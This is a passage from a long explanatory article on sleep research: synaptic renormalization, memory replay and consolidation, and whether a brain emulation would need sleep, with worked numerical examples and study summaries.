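| Morning | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 8 | 8 | Neither pair |
| Evening | 8, 8 | 6, 6 | 16 | 12 | Both pairs |
| After uniform scaling | 4.6, 4.6 | 3.4, 3.4 | 9.1 | 6.9 | A and B |
| After selective weakening | 6, 6 | 2, 2 | 12 | 4 | A and B |

By evening the lesson is stored in the synapses, but the neuron's firing doesn't show it, because the neuron fires for the incidental pair too. A second day without sleep makes this worse. Suppose a new lesson should add 4 to both B and C, while incidental events add 2 to A and D. B is already at 8, so it can gain only 2 before it reaches the ceiling of 10. A, B and C end up at 10 and D at 8, so the neuron responds almost the same way to all its inputs.

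Both remedies in the table bring the total strength back from 28 to the morning's 16. Uniform scaling multiplies every synapse by 16/28, or about 0.57. The neuron now fires only for the lesson, but the lesson's input barely exceeds the threshold, so a little random variation would stop the neuron from firing. Selective weakening takes 2 from each of the lesson's synapses and 4 from each of the others. This puts the lesson's input 3 above the threshold and the incidental pair's 5 below it. Both methods make room for new learning, but only selective weakening makes the old lesson stand out more.

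### Measuring synapses after sleep

If the hypothesis is right, synapses should be larger after waking than after sleep. To test this, de Vivo and colleagues, including Tononi and Cirelli, used an electron microscope to examine tissue from three groups of four mice. One group had slept for at least 75% of about the first seven hours of daylight, when mice normally rest. Another had been awake for at least 70% of the first seven hours of the night. Experimenters had kept the third group awake during the day by giving them new objects. With two awake groups, the team could separate the effect of sleep from the effects of time of day and of being kept awake.

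The team used the microscope to image blocks of cortex about 25 micrometres across, from areas that handle movement and touch. Annotators traced the synapses by hand without knowing which group each mouse belonged to, and the final analysis included 6,920 synapses. The team measured the area where the incoming fibre touches the spine, a tiny bump on the receiving neuron's branch. Stronger synapses have a larger contact area.

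After sleep, the contact area was on average 18.9% smaller than after natural waking and 17.5% smaller than after enforced waking. The two awake groups did not differ. The thickness of the neurons' branches was the same in all three groups, so the tissue as a whole had not shrunk. The number of synapses did not change either. Nobody has made the equivalent measurement in people, but Tononi told UW–Madison that, if people are like mice, trillions of synapses in the human cortex could get nearly 20% slimmer every night.

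Of the statistical models that de Vivo and colleagues compared, one in which larger synapses were less likely to shrink fitted best. A model in which every synapse shrank by the same proportion fitted poorly. Contact areas in the largest fifth of synapses were about the same after sleep as after waking. Spines that contained compartments for recycling receptors and membrane had contact areas 21 to 25% smaller after sleep, while spines without these compartments did not change significantly. The larger, more stable synapses might hold established memories, though the microscope could not show what any synapse stored.

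The main limitation is that the team measured each synapse only once, in a dead mouse. It inferred the change by comparing different animals, so it could not rule out that some synapses grew during sleep. According to *Effects of sleep and waking on the synaptic ultrastructure*, the mice were also only a month old, which makes them adolescents.

### Receptors that leave the synapse

An independent laboratory at Johns Hopkins University published molecular evidence in the same issue of *Science*. In *Homer1a drives homeostatic scaling-down of excitatory synapses during sleep*, Diering, Nirujogi and colleagues measured AMPA receptors, which detect the transmitter glutamate. A synapse with more of these receptors is stronger. The team compared eight mouse brains taken four hours into the night, when the mice were mostly awake, with eight taken four hours into the day, when they were mostly asleep.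 Synapses from the daytime brains contained less of two AMPA receptor components. The total amount in the forebrain was the same, so the receptors had moved out of the synapses.

Unlike the electron microscope, the team's other method could follow individual synapses. They looked through a window in the skull at 383 spines in four living mice, at ten in the evening and ten in the morning. The amount of receptor fell on average, decreasing in 221 spines (58%) and increasing in 162 (42%).

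Receptor loss was greatest in the spines that had the most receptors during waking, which seems to contradict de Vivo's finding that the largest synapses are spared. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Diering's "high" group was the 168 spines above the average, about 44% of the total, and probably included many that would fall in de Vivo's smaller four-fifths. The result is also statistically expected, since some spines count as high because of a chance fluctuation on the evening of the measurement, and those will tend to be lower the next morning regardless of sleep. Neither study settles what determines which synapses weaken, the detail an emulation's builders would most need.

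Diering and colleagues identified a protein, Homer1a, that is involved in weakening synapses during sleep. Neurons make Homer1a when they are active, but high levels of noradrenaline keep it out of the synapses during waking. When noradrenaline falls, Homer1a enters the synapses and changes the signalling of nearby receptors, and AMPA receptors leave. Neuroscience News' *Sleep Deprivation Handicaps Brain’s Ability to Form New Memories* reports 250% more Homer1a in the synapses of sleeping mice than in those of awake mice. In mice without the Homer1a gene, AMPA receptor levels did not fall during sleep.

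The team then gave mice a mild shock in a chamber and injected a drug that blocks the receptors Homer1a acts on. When the drug took effect during the sleep phase, the mice froze more the next day, both in that chamber and in a new one. The drug made no difference when injected just before the active phase. Diering and colleagues suspect that, without the usual weakening of synapses, the fear memory was stronger but less specific. The four-synapse neuron had a similar fault in the evening, when it fired for both pairs. But mice missing the Homer1a gene had normal memories of the chamber, perhaps because they had compensated during development.

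One of Diering's results fits the hypothesis badly. Mice kept awake for the first four hours of the day had no more AMPA receptors in their synapses than mice that had slept, although de Vivo's mice still had large synapses after being kept awake for seven hours. The sleep-deprived mice also had more Homer1a in their synapses than the sleeping mice, apparently because adenosine had built up. Diering and colleagues think that a very sleepy brain begins to weaken its synapses before it falls asleep. If so, the weakening depends on chemical conditions that usually accompany sleep but can also occur while an animal is awake.

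### Regions and measures that disagree

The hypothesis is about the whole brain, but much of the evidence comes from the cortex, and the hippocampus behaves differently. In *Sleep spindles promote hippocampal network downregulation during sleep*, Niethard, Pagano and colleagues (2026) tracked 1,335 hippocampal neurons in seven mice with a fluorescent calcium sensor. Only 28% were active during waking, compared with 42% in deep NREM sleep and 48% in REM sleep. Activity did not decline within single episodes of either kind of sleep, whereas the same researchers had seen it decline in both in the cortex.

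Some renormalization did seem to occur across several episodes. Neurons that were active in one episode of NREM sleep tended to be less active in the next. Their activity fell more when the first episode contained more sleep spindles, which are bursts of brain waves at 10 to 16 cycles a second. The density of slow waves alone did not predict this drop. In the hippocampus, then, spindles and REM sleep may cause some of the renormalization that Tononi and Cirelli attribute to slow waves. However, the sensor records activity, not synaptic strength, and the awake mice were resting quietly on a treadmill, which probably makes waking look less active than it usually is.

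*Sleep differentially modulates synaptic vesicle protein 2A and spine density* reports that in the mouse cortex, the density of spines fell over the normal sleep period while a protein on the sending side of the synapse increased. Sleep deprivation had the opposite effect on both. Whether sleep appears to reduce connections or build them up may therefore depend on which side of the synapse is measured.

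Keith Hengen, Gina Turrigiano and colleagues lowered the firing rates of neurons in the visual cortex of rats by closing one of the animals' eyes. They reported in 2016 that the rates returned to normal during waking and that sleep inhibited this recovery. The finding doesn't contradict the idea that sleep weakens synapses, because the rates had to rise to recover. But it shows that one kind of homeostatic adjustment happens mainly during waking.

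It is also unclear how sleep would weaken synapses. According to *Linking Network Activity to Synaptic Plasticity during Sleep*, the best-known way for a neuron to scale down all its synapses takes hours to days and seems to need unusually high firing. In the original experiment, 48 hours of overactivity in neurons in a dish reduced their synapses' responses to about 66% of normal. Sleep lasts a few hours and does not obviously provide that overactivity. A faster mechanism weakens particular synapses within minutes to hours, but it depends on the relative timing of spikes in the two neurons that each synapse connects.

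Slow waves may not simply reflect synaptic strength either. The hypothesis links stronger synapses to larger slow waves, because strongly connected neurons switch on and off more closely together. *Deficient synaptic neurotransmission results in a persistent sleep-like cortical activity* (Guillaumin, Harding and colleagues, 2025) describes five mice with a mutation that makes their synapses release less transmitter. These mice generally had more slow-wave activity than normal mice, and their OFF periods in NREM sleep often lasted several seconds. Long OFF periods also appeared while they were awake. After six hours without sleep, their slow-wave activity rose less than usual. Guillaumin and colleagues suggest that the mice may always be under high sleep pressure, or that the sleep-like activity during waking relieves some of that pressure.

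The evidence that sleep causes a net weakening of synapses is therefore good for the outer layers of a young mouse's cortex and patchier elsewhere. All of it so far compares sleep as a whole with waking as a whole. To find out which part of sleep weakens synapses, an experimenter has to produce that part separately.

### OFF periods in an awake brain

In a study published in *Nature Neuroscience* in June 2026, Driessen and colleagues, including Tononi and Cirelli, did this by imposing OFF periods on awake mice. In ten genetically altered mice, light activated inhibitory neurons that help produce natural slow waves, and these silenced their neighbours. In nine mice with a different genetic alteration, light silenced the excitatory neurons directly. Only one side of the brain received light.

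The half hour of light pulses imitated a night's progress from long OFF periods to short ones. It began with one 180-millisecond pulse a second, followed by shorter pulses at two and then three a second. Apart from short breaks, the patch was lit 18 to 30% of the time.

In the sleep that followed, slow-wave activity on the treated side was lower by roughly half to three-quarters of a standard deviation. OFF periods were about as frequent and as long on both sides, but neurons on the treated side switched in and out of them less synchronously, as expected from weaker connections. The two sides became equal again after about three hours of recovery sleep in one kind of mouse and five in the other. Shining the light on five mice without the light-sensitive proteins had no effect.

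To measure the synapses, the team repeated the procedure with eight mice of each type and killed them immediately afterward, before they could sleep. Synapses from the treated side contained fewer AMPA receptors with a component called GluA1, and less of that component carried a phosphate group associated with strong synapses. Both changes were similar in size to those after natural NREM sleep. The eight control mice showed no significant difference between the two sides. This is the best evidence so far that alternating between firing and silence weakens synapses, because both sides of the brain had the same hours awake, the same hormones and presumably the same rise in adenosine.

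The evidence that a steady reduction in firing does not lower slow-wave activity comes mainly from six mice with a different light-driven protein. The team also steadily lowered firing in the five mice whose inhibitory neurons were under light control. The result in those mice narrowly missed significance (p = 0.063, against the usual cut-off of 0.05), but OFF periods reduced slow-wave activity more than steady inhibition did in all five. A small benefit from rest alone remains possible.

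The floor-texture memory test compared nine mice that were free to sleep, 13 kept awake, and eight kept awake with OFF periods imposed on both sides of the brain. The team copied the timing of the OFF periods from a recording of a mouse in recovery sleep. The mice with imposed OFF periods matched the performance of the free sleepers, but the free sleepers had slept for only about 45% of the hour, so the comparison was with the benefit of a short nap.

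The team did not try steady inhibition in the memory test or the receptor measurement, so lower firing might have been enough to produce those two benefits. The receptor measurement also pooled all the synapses in a disc of cortex three millimetres wide, so it shows a net fall but not whether the right synapses weakened.

The experiments covered areas for movement and touch and part of the parietal cortex. In *Making waves* (de Chassey, 2026), the Stanford sleep researcher Luis de Lecea says it is unclear whether the method would work elsewhere in the cortex. Adrien Peyrache of McGill University adds that nobody knows whether treating one region can change the whole brain's need for sleep. In NIH's *Researchers trigger sleep's restorative effect in parts of the awake brain* (2026), Cirelli describes the procedure as "forcing sleep in a local region of the brain" and compares it to the way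 dolphins sleep, with one half of the brain at a time. She hopes to try something similar in people with magnetic stimulation through the skull.

Driessen and colleagues also point out that patches of a tired brain enter OFF periods spontaneously. These sporadic episodes can impair performance when they happen in a region the animal is using. The OFF periods imposed by laser might also have impaired performance, but the experiment was not designed to measure this.

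### Sleep and criticality

Another proposal describes what sleep restores in terms of the whole network. A network is critical when its activity is balanced between dying out and spreading without limit. The simplest measure is the branching ratio, σ, which is the average number of neurons that each firing neuron causes to fire next. If one neuron starts a cascade and σ is less than 1, the expected number of firings is

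1 + σ + σ² + σ³ + … = 1/(1 − σ)

When σ is 0.90, a cascade involves 10 firings on average, and when σ is 0.98, it involves 50. As σ approaches 1, the average grows without limit and cascades of every size occur. Above 1, a cascade can keep growing until something stops it. Physicists call these cascades avalanches. Models suggest that networks near the critical point can store and transmit the most information.

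In 2024, Hengen and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis reported that sleep brings the cortex back towards this point. They recorded many neurons in the visual cortex of young rats for 10 to 14 days. According to WashU, avalanches of all sizes occurred when the rats had just woken from restorative sleep, but they became smaller and smaller as the rats stayed awake. When the team kept rats awake for longer, the animals' brains moved further from criticality. The distance from criticality was also a better predictor than slow-wave activity of when the rats would next sleep.

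Two later studies complicate this account. *Inhibitory Decay and Supercritical Brain Dynamics During Sleep Deprivation* describes 26 people who stayed awake for 36 hours and had seven brain scans. Their branching ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.08, so their brains moved past the critical point, towards larger avalanches. One would expect this if waking strengthens excitatory synapses, but it is the opposite of what happened in the rats. The methods were very different, since the scans tracked blood flow in whole regions and the rats' electrodes recorded the spikes of single neurons. The change was largest in visual, sensory and movement networks. It correlated with how sleepy people felt but hardly at all with their lapses of attention, so it is uncertain how much harm it did.

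Sooter, Fontenele and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and measuring proximity to criticality based on univariate time series*, criticise existing measures as ad hoc. They instead fit a statistical model to a recording and calculate how easily one could distinguish that model from the nearest critical model. In mice and rats, the cortex was closest to criticality during waking and moved away from it in sleep. Hengen is also an author of this study, and the two findings are compatible because a brain could be far from criticality during sleep and still wake up closer to it than it was the evening before.

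Criticality is compatible with the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, because changing the strength of synapses is one way to change the branching ratio. But criticality is a less demanding target, since a network can have a branching ratio of exactly 1 without retaining anything it learned.

### An emulation that learns

An emulation with fixed synapses, like Andregg's digital fly, would never need renormalization. But if an emulation includes the brain's own rules for changing synapses, and waking experience strengthens synapses on balance in the original person, it will do so in the copy too. This is true at level 4 of Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, which models only spikes and synapses, and at finer levels.

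The builders could remove the ceiling on synaptic strength, since a number in memory can be as large as they like. Synapses would then no longer saturate, but the neuron in the example would still fire for everything. Removing the ceiling could also start a runaway process in which stronger synapses cause more firing and more firing strengthens the synapses. The builders could instead write a new learning rule that weakens one synapse whenever it strengthens another, but the person would then learn differently from the original, making the copy less faithful.

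The problem therefore passes the first part of the test, at least if Tononi and Cirelli are right about the cortex. Whether an emulation would have to sleep to solve it depends on how much of the solution consists of adjusting the overall strength of synapses.

### Multiplying every weight by a constant

An engineer would first think of multiplying all the synaptic strengths by the same number, as in the third row of the table. This takes one multiplication per synapse, which is less computation than simulating a second of ordinary thought. The operators could do it without dreams, slow waves or eight hours of sleep, either in an instant while the emulation was paused or in steps too small to notice while the person was awake.

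Uniform scaling would pull synapses away from their ceiling and reduce excessive firing. It could also correct the branching ratio, which in a simple network is proportional to the average strength of the connections. To bring σ from 1.08 back to 0.98, the operators would multiply every strength by 0.98/1.08, or about 0.91. They would probably need a different constant for each region, because the human scans showed more drift in some networks than in others. If the cause is weaker inhibition, as the scanning study's model suggests, they should strengthen the inhibitory synapses instead.

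Suppose the operators multiplied every strength by 0.82 each night, to match the 18% fall that de Vivo and colleagues found. Synapses that took part in the day's learning would regain what they lost. An unused synapse would keep 82% of its strength after one night, 67% after two and 14% after ten. Its strength relative to other unused synapses would stay the same, but it would soon be too weak to make a neuron fire. People remember songs and faces they haven't thought about for years, so the brain must protect some synapses from this weakening or strengthen them again.

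### Choosing which synapses to weaken

Selective weakening needs information that a single multiplication does not. Something has to determine which synapses matter.

Synapse strength is the easiest criterion to apply because a level 4 emulation already contains it. A program could leave the strongest fifth of synapses alone and shrink the rest, following de Vivo's statistical model. Old, well-established memories would probably survive. But an important lesson that the person encountered only once might leave a weaker trace than something trivial they had seen a hundred times, and the program would then shrink the wrong one. Diering's results also leave some doubt about whether the brain spares its strongest synapses.

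If the brain marks synapses chemically, for example with recycling compartments or Homer1a, the builders would have to model those markers or find a simpler variable that behaved the same way. A level 7 emulation might include the markers, but a scan that recorded only wiring and synapse size would miss them.

With software, operators could save a copy of every synaptic strength each morning and compare it with the strengths in the evening, which would give them an exact record of the day's changes, a record no brain has. They could then undo small changes and keep large ones, or return an unused synapse to its exact old value. But they could not tell from this record whether a small change was noise or the one detail that made sense of something learned years before. To find out, they would have to see how the change worked together with old memories, most directly by activating those memories.

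This is what Tononi and Cirelli think spontaneous activity does in sleep. If they are right, the emulation needs that activity, and just lowering the numbers that represent synaptic strength would not be enough. Driessen's experiment suggests that the emulation might be able to have the activity while awake. Its operators could impose OFF periods on one patch of simulated cortex after another, without lasers or genetic engineering, and the person would lose the full use of only one patch at a time.

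How far local treatment could replace sleep depends on how widely a memory is spread across the brain. Driessen and colleagues doubt that it would be enough, because they expect that the brain must be disconnected from its surroundings for circuits throughout it to become active together. Although a patch of brain that switches on and off alone can weaken its own synapses, it can't take part in replaying an experience whose sights, sounds and places are stored in several regions.

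## Consolidating memories

Replay may help determine which synapses weaken during sleep, and many researchers think it also turns new memories into lasting ones, a process they call consolidation. A new memory is easy to lose, but over hours, weeks or even years it becomes more stable and comes to depend on different parts of the brain. People usually remember more if they sleep after learning, but it is less clear whether sleep itself consolidates the memory or whether quiet rest would work as well.

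### Two memory systems

In 1953, a surgeon removed large parts of a man's hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain's temporal lobes, to control his epilepsy. The patient, known as H.M., kept his intelligence and his memories of the distant past, but he lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation. Afterwards, he could hardly form new memories of facts or events. With practice, he could still learn skills such as tracing a figure while watching it in a mirror.

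*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) explains this pattern by arguing that the hippocampus learns fast and the cortex learns slowly. An experience activates neurons across the cortex, and the hippocampus stores a compressed version of that activity in relatively few neurons, each responding to a particular combination of things. The synapses between those neurons strengthen, so a fragment of the experience, such as a street corner, can later reactivate all of them. Return connections then recreate the original activity in the cortex.

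The cortex learns from every experience too, but its synapses change so little each time that it cannot store an event after one exposure. Whenever the hippocampus recreates the event, the cortical synapses change a little more. After enough repetitions, the cortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus. On this theory, H.M.'s oldest memories had already reached that stage.

Animal experiments support the theory. In two of them, rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of learning something later performed no better than chance. Rats that lost it after a longer delay did much better, even though more time had passed since they learned the task. Something must have strengthened the memory outside the hippocampus before the operation, because older memories could never be stronger than newer ones if the brain only stored a hippocampal copy that faded quickly and a cortical copy that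 faded slowly. This strengthening takes days or weeks in rats, while some people with severe damage lose memories going back 15 years or more.

### Why the cortex learns slowly

Memories eventually end up in the cortex, but McClelland and colleagues used an artificial neural network to show what would go wrong if the cortex stored them immediately. The network, which the psychologist David Rumelhart had designed, learned facts about plants and animals. Given "robin" and "can", for example, it had to answer "grow", "move" and "fly". It went through all the facts 500 times, changing its connections slightly after each fact.

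The network gradually learned to represent similar things in similar ways. After it learned that a sparrow is a bird, it could answer other questions about sparrows correctly, because its representation of a sparrow overlapped with those of robins and canaries. But this overlap also allows new learning to damage old learning. McClelland and colleagues next taught the network that penguins are birds that swim and cannot fly. When it practised only the penguin facts, it learned them quickly but began to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as if they could swim and not fly. When the penguin facts were mixed in with many others, it learned them more slowly and forgot almost nothing.

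A smaller, invented example shows why mixing helps. A unit should give 1 for a bird that flies and 0 for one that doesn't. It adds up the weights of whichever connections are active. One connection is active for every bird, one only for robins and one only for penguins. After each example, the active weights change according to a simple rule:

change in weight = *ε* × (correct answer − actual answer)

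Here *ε* is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The unit starts out knowing about robins.

| | Bird weight | Robin weight | Penguin weight | Answer for robin | Answer for penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning about penguins | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| After practising penguins alone | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| After practising both in turn | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 1 | 0 |

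Training on penguins alone lowers the weight that all birds share, so the unit's answer for robins gets worse even though it has had no new training on robins. When penguin and robin examples alternate, each robin example corrects the error introduced by the previous penguin example, and the weights settle at values that work for both.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learning when a neural network trains on something new. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it by training a network on two lists of word pairs, one after the other. The network lost almost all of the first list before it got anything right on the second. People who learn the second list thoroughly can still recall more than half of the first.

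Engineers can reduce the damage by making the network's representations overlap less, but the network then generalises less well. McClelland and colleagues argue that the brain avoids this trade-off by having two memory systems, one of each kind. The hippocampus represents experiences separately, so it can store them quickly. The cortex uses overlapping representations, and the hippocampus repeats new material to it, mixed with other experiences, until the cortex has learned it.

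This theory does not require sleep. McClelland and colleagues list deliberate rehearsal and reminiscence alongside sleep as times when the hippocampus could train the cortex. In *Considerations arising from a complementary learning systems perspective on hippocampus and neocortex*, McClelland and Goddard describe replay as interleaved with ongoing experience. Evidence that sleep plays this role therefore has to come from recordings and experiments.

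### Three rhythms in NREM sleep

Some neurons in a rat's hippocampus fire only when the rat is in a particular place, so running through a maze makes them fire in a particular order. During NREM sleep afterward, they often fire in the same order, but 5 to 20 times faster. *Sleep's Contribution to Memory Formation* (Lutz, Harkotte and Born, 2026) reviews this evidence and describes how three brain rhythms seem to carry the replayed memory to the cortex.

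The slowest rhythm is the slow oscillation, in which neurons across the cortex alternate between OFF and ON periods less than once a second. The start of an ON period tends to trigger a spindle in the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. The spindles that matter most for memory run at about 12 to 15 cycles a second. Neurons are especially excitable at one moment in each spindle cycle, and the hippocampus tends to produce ripples at those moments. Ripples are very brief bursts at 80 to 100 cycles a second in people and more than 180 in rodents. They usually accompany replay, and a burst lasting a tenth of a second could cover between half a second and two seconds of a rat's run.

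This nesting could help in several ways. The OFF period synchronises the cortex, so many regions become receptive together. The spindle suppresses most signals from the senses. When it coincides with an ON period, it also lets extra calcium into the branches of cortical neurons, which favours changes in their synapses. The ripple supplies the memory, and neurons in the cortex replay their part of it about 40 to 50 milliseconds after the hippocampus does, as one would expect if the hippocampus leads.

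Lutz and colleagues found that only about 7 to 15% of slow oscillations coincide with a spindle, and fewer than 5% coincide with both a spindle and a ripple. The last figure is probably too low, because ripples are local and the researchers recorded them at just one place in the hippocampus.

The timing of these rhythms matters as well as their presence. In one experiment on mice, researchers used light to trigger spindles in the thalamus. Spindles triggered during ON periods improved the animals' memory of where they had received a shock and where objects had been. Spindles triggered at other times had no effect on memory, although they still organised the hippocampal ripples.

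Some slow waves may weaken memories. Researchers trained rats to control the firing of neurons in their own motor cortex, then interfered with those neurons during sleep. The rats did worse at the task the next time if the interference came during the ON periods of slow oscillations, but better if it came during delta waves, which run at about 1 to 4 cycles a second. If this is right, the slow-wave activity that researchers use to measure sleep need combines waves that consolidate memories with waves that weaken them. The two are hard to tell apart, though, and another study linked delta waves in rats to better memory. Spindles may also have a double role. Niethard and colleagues found that activity in the mouse hippocampus drops within a second or so of a spindle's start.

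### Blocking replay

Recordings can show that replay accompanies better memory, but not that replay causes the improvement. In 2009, Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues tested this by interrupting ripples in sleeping rats. The rats learned a maze with eight arms, the same three of which always held food. During an hour of rest and sleep after each day's training, whenever a computer detected a ripple, it cut the ripple short with an electrical pulse to the hippocampus. Control rats received the same kind of pulse about a tenth of a second later, after the ripple had ended. The rats whose ripples were cut short learned the maze more slowly than the controls.

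*Disruption of ripple-associated hippocampal activity during rest impairs spatial learning in the rat* (2010) reports a similar result from a comparison within each rat. Each rat learned two mazes and rested after each, but the researchers disrupted ripples after only one of them. The rats learned the other maze faster, which differences between animals can't explain.

In a later experiment described by Lutz and colleagues, researchers trained animals to find goals in different environments and then disrupted the reactivation of only one. The animals had trouble remembering the goals in that environment but not in the others. This result makes it unlikely that an electrical pulse harms the hippocampus in some general way that only shows when the pulse lands on a ripple.

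During sleep, the hippocampus also seems to help consolidate memories that don't depend on it at first. Rats explored two identical objects and then either slept or stayed awake for two hours. Three weeks later, only the rats that had slept could tell a familiar object from a new one. When researchers used a drug to silence the hippocampus during those two hours, sleep no longer helped.

### Prompting replay

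In 2007, Björn Rasch and colleagues reported an attempt to prompt replay in people in *Odor cues during slow-wave sleep prompt declarative memory consolidation*. Volunteers smelled a rose scent while they learned the positions of matching cards. When the researchers released the scent again during deep NREM sleep, the volunteers later remembered about 97% of the positions they had known before bed, compared with about 86% without it. The scent did not help during REM sleep or waking, or when volunteers had not smelled it while learning. It also did not improve a skill that doesn't depend on the hippocampus.

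These comparisons are hard to explain if sleep only shields memories from new experiences, because the volunteers slept in both conditions and the smell helped only when it was a reminder of what they had learned. *Odor-evoked category reactivation in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex during sleep promotes memory consolidation* paired each of four kinds of picture with its own smell, such as cedar or garlic. Brain scans during sleep showed signs that a smell had reactivated the category paired with it.

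The most direct human evidence comes from people who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their epileptic seizures. In a 2023 study, *Augmenting hippocampal–prefrontal neuronal synchrony during sleep enhances memory consolidation in humans*, Geva-Sagiv, Mankin and colleagues used a computer to track slow waves near the hippocampus and stimulate the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, in time with them. The stimulation increased spindles and synchronized ripples more closely with the rhythms of the cortex and thalamus.

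The study involved 18 patients, according to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists enhance memory consolidation by using brain stimulation to augment neuronal synchrony*. Freethink's *Zapping the brain during sleep helps memories form* reports that they learned 25 pairs of images before an ordinary night and 25 new pairs before a night of stimulation. All six who received stimulation in the prefrontal cortex did better after the stimulated night. Practice probably doesn't explain this, because the same stimulation at the wrong moments didn't produce this benefit and sometimes did harm. Improvement was also greater in patients whose rhythms changed more.

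The experiment included only six people, all with epilepsy, and their sleep may not be typical. UCLA Health's *Deep-brain stimulation during sleep strengthens memory* discloses that three of the researchers hold a related patent. Still, the experiment changed the timing of the rhythms inside the human brain and found the effect on memory expected from the rodent work.

### Memory in REM sleep

Researchers once thought that NREM sleep consolidated facts and events while REM sleep consolidated skills. Lutz and colleagues conclude that the field must abandon this division. Skills can benefit from NREM sleep, and in one study a drug that suppressed REM sleep improved people's memory for a finger-tapping sequence.

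REM sleep has been hard to study because waking an animal every time it enters REM also causes stress. During REM sleep, the rodent hippocampus produces a steady theta rhythm of several cycles a second, which depends on inhibitory neurons in the nearby medial septum. In *Causal evidence for the role of REM sleep theta rhythm in contextual memory consolidation*, Boyce, Glasgow and colleagues (2016) left the mice asleep and used light to silence those neurons during REM sleep in a critical period after learning.

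When Boyce and colleagues silenced certain neurons in mice during REM sleep, the mice later failed to notice that an object had moved to a new place, and they showed less fear of a chamber where they had received a shock. Silencing the same neurons for a similar length of time outside REM sleep had no effect on memory. The experiment showed that memory depends on some aspect of these neurons' activity during REM sleep, but it did not establish that REM sleep replays memories, because the silenced neurons don't store the memory and may affect the hippocampus in several ways.

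*Transient reactivation of small ensembles of adult-born neurons during REM sleep supports memory consolidation in mice* provides more specific evidence, linking consolidation to the reactivation of small groups of young hippocampal neurons during REM sleep. Most attempts to find whole firing sequences replayed in REM sleep have failed, though. The best evidence for such replay so far comes from the motor cortex of rats learning to reach for food.

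People may depend less on REM sleep for memory than mice do. Lutz and colleagues mention a patient with brainstem damage who had almost no normal signs of REM sleep but no memory impairment. This suggests that a person can form ordinary lasting memories with very little normal REM sleep. However, a single case can't rule out a subtle effect, and REM sleep may matter more for emotional memories.

### Replay and rest while awake

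Replay also happens while an animal is awake, when it pauses or rests quietly. Awake replay can run forwards or backwards, and it sometimes runs through a route before the animal takes it, so it may help with planning as well as memory. Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012), in *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, disrupted ripples in rats as they learned to alternate between the arms of a maze. The rats had lasting trouble with the part of the task that required them to remember where they had just been. Replay during later rest remained intact, but it evidently could not make up for the ripples lost during learning.

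Quiet rest also seems to help people remember. In 2012, Michaela Dewar and colleagues read two short stories to older adults. After one story, the listeners rested for ten minutes in a dark room, and after the other, they played a spot-the-difference game. A week later, they still remembered more of the story that was followed by rest. Other studies have found that resting with closed eyes can help memory about as much as a nap.

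Those who think sleep is special respond that replay may have different effects during sleep and waking. During waking, high levels of the chemical acetylcholine suppress the output of the hippocampus, so information flows mainly from the cortex into the hippocampus. In deep NREM sleep, acetylcholine falls and the flow reverses. Replay during waking might therefore have trouble reaching the cortex.

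Several results support this reply. Reminding rats or people of something they had learned to fear strengthened the memory during deep NREM sleep but weakened it during waking. Silencing the hippocampus after rats had explored new objects abolished the benefit of sleep, but in awake rats it improved later memory. In recordings from people with epilepsy, patterns of brain activity from when they viewed a picture reappeared with ripples in NREM sleep, but not with ripples in waking. The later part of the pattern reappeared this way only for pictures they went on to remember.

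Lutz and colleagues suggest that awake replay strengthens a memory only soon after learning and in the same surroundings, while later replay elsewhere may interfere with it. This would reconcile the findings, but it would also mean that sleep is one of several times when the brain consolidates memories. It also leaves open whether an awake brain could consolidate memories as a sleeping one does if someone altered its acetylcholine levels.

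### Benefits that shrank

In a 2021 review, Maren Cordi and Rasch, who had led the odour experiment, argued that the benefits of sleep for memory were smaller, less reliable and more dependent on the task than many researchers had assumed. Several well-known findings had failed to replicate, and many of the original studies were small.

Claims about which memories sleep strengthens most have held up poorly. In 2011, researchers reported that sleep helps people most with material they expect to need. *Future-relevant memories are not selectively strengthened during sleep* repeated the test online with word pairs. Half the participants knew they would be tested again after 12 hours, and the other half expected different tasks. Those who slept remembered more than those who stayed awake, but expecting a test did not increase the benefit of sleep.

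The estimated memory benefit of playing sounds in time with slow waves has declined more steeply. A meta-analysis estimated a large effect size of 0.99 for studies from 2013, but −0.39 for studies from 2021, meaning that people remembered less with the sounds than without them. Only the studies' date accounted for the fall. The analysis also estimated that about a third of the participants had heard the sounds in their sleep, so they may have known which condition they were in. Lutz and colleagues cite successful stimulation experiments, some of which used such sounds, as proof that slow oscillations cause consolidation. That claim is too strong given the later results, although they don't affect the experiments with electrodes or light.

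The basic finding that sleep helps memory has held up better. In a meta-analysis of memory for events and learned material, Sabrina Berres and Edgar Erdfelder (2021) found that sleep had a robust, moderate benefit, which depended partly on how researchers tested memory and designed the comparison. The benefit may not last. In one experiment on learning facts, the effect size fell from 0.72 at first to 0.35 a week later, when it was no longer statistically significant.

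A modest benefit from one night doesn't mean that consolidation is unimportant. A simplified version of the theory of complementary learning systems shows why. Suppose a memory has strength *h* in the hippocampus and *c* in the cortex. The hippocampal memory fades at a rate *D*, and replay adds to the cortical memory at a rate *C*:

d*h*/d*t* = −*Dh*

d*c*/d*t* = *Ch*

If the cortex forgets nothing, the memory's strength there eventually reaches (*C*/*D*) × *h*₀, where *h*₀ is its starting strength in the hippocampus. With invented values of 0.1 a day for *D* and 0.05 for *C*, that is half of *h*₀. Without replay on the first day, the cortex would still reach about 90% of that, but without any replay at all it would get nothing. An experiment that removes one night of sleep could therefore find a small effect even if replay is essential over a lifetime. But the equations don't show that replay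 is essential or that it must happen in sleep.

### Protecting, reorganizing and needing sleep

The debate conflates three claims that need different evidence: that sleep protects memories from interference, that it actively reorganizes them, and that only sleep can do so.

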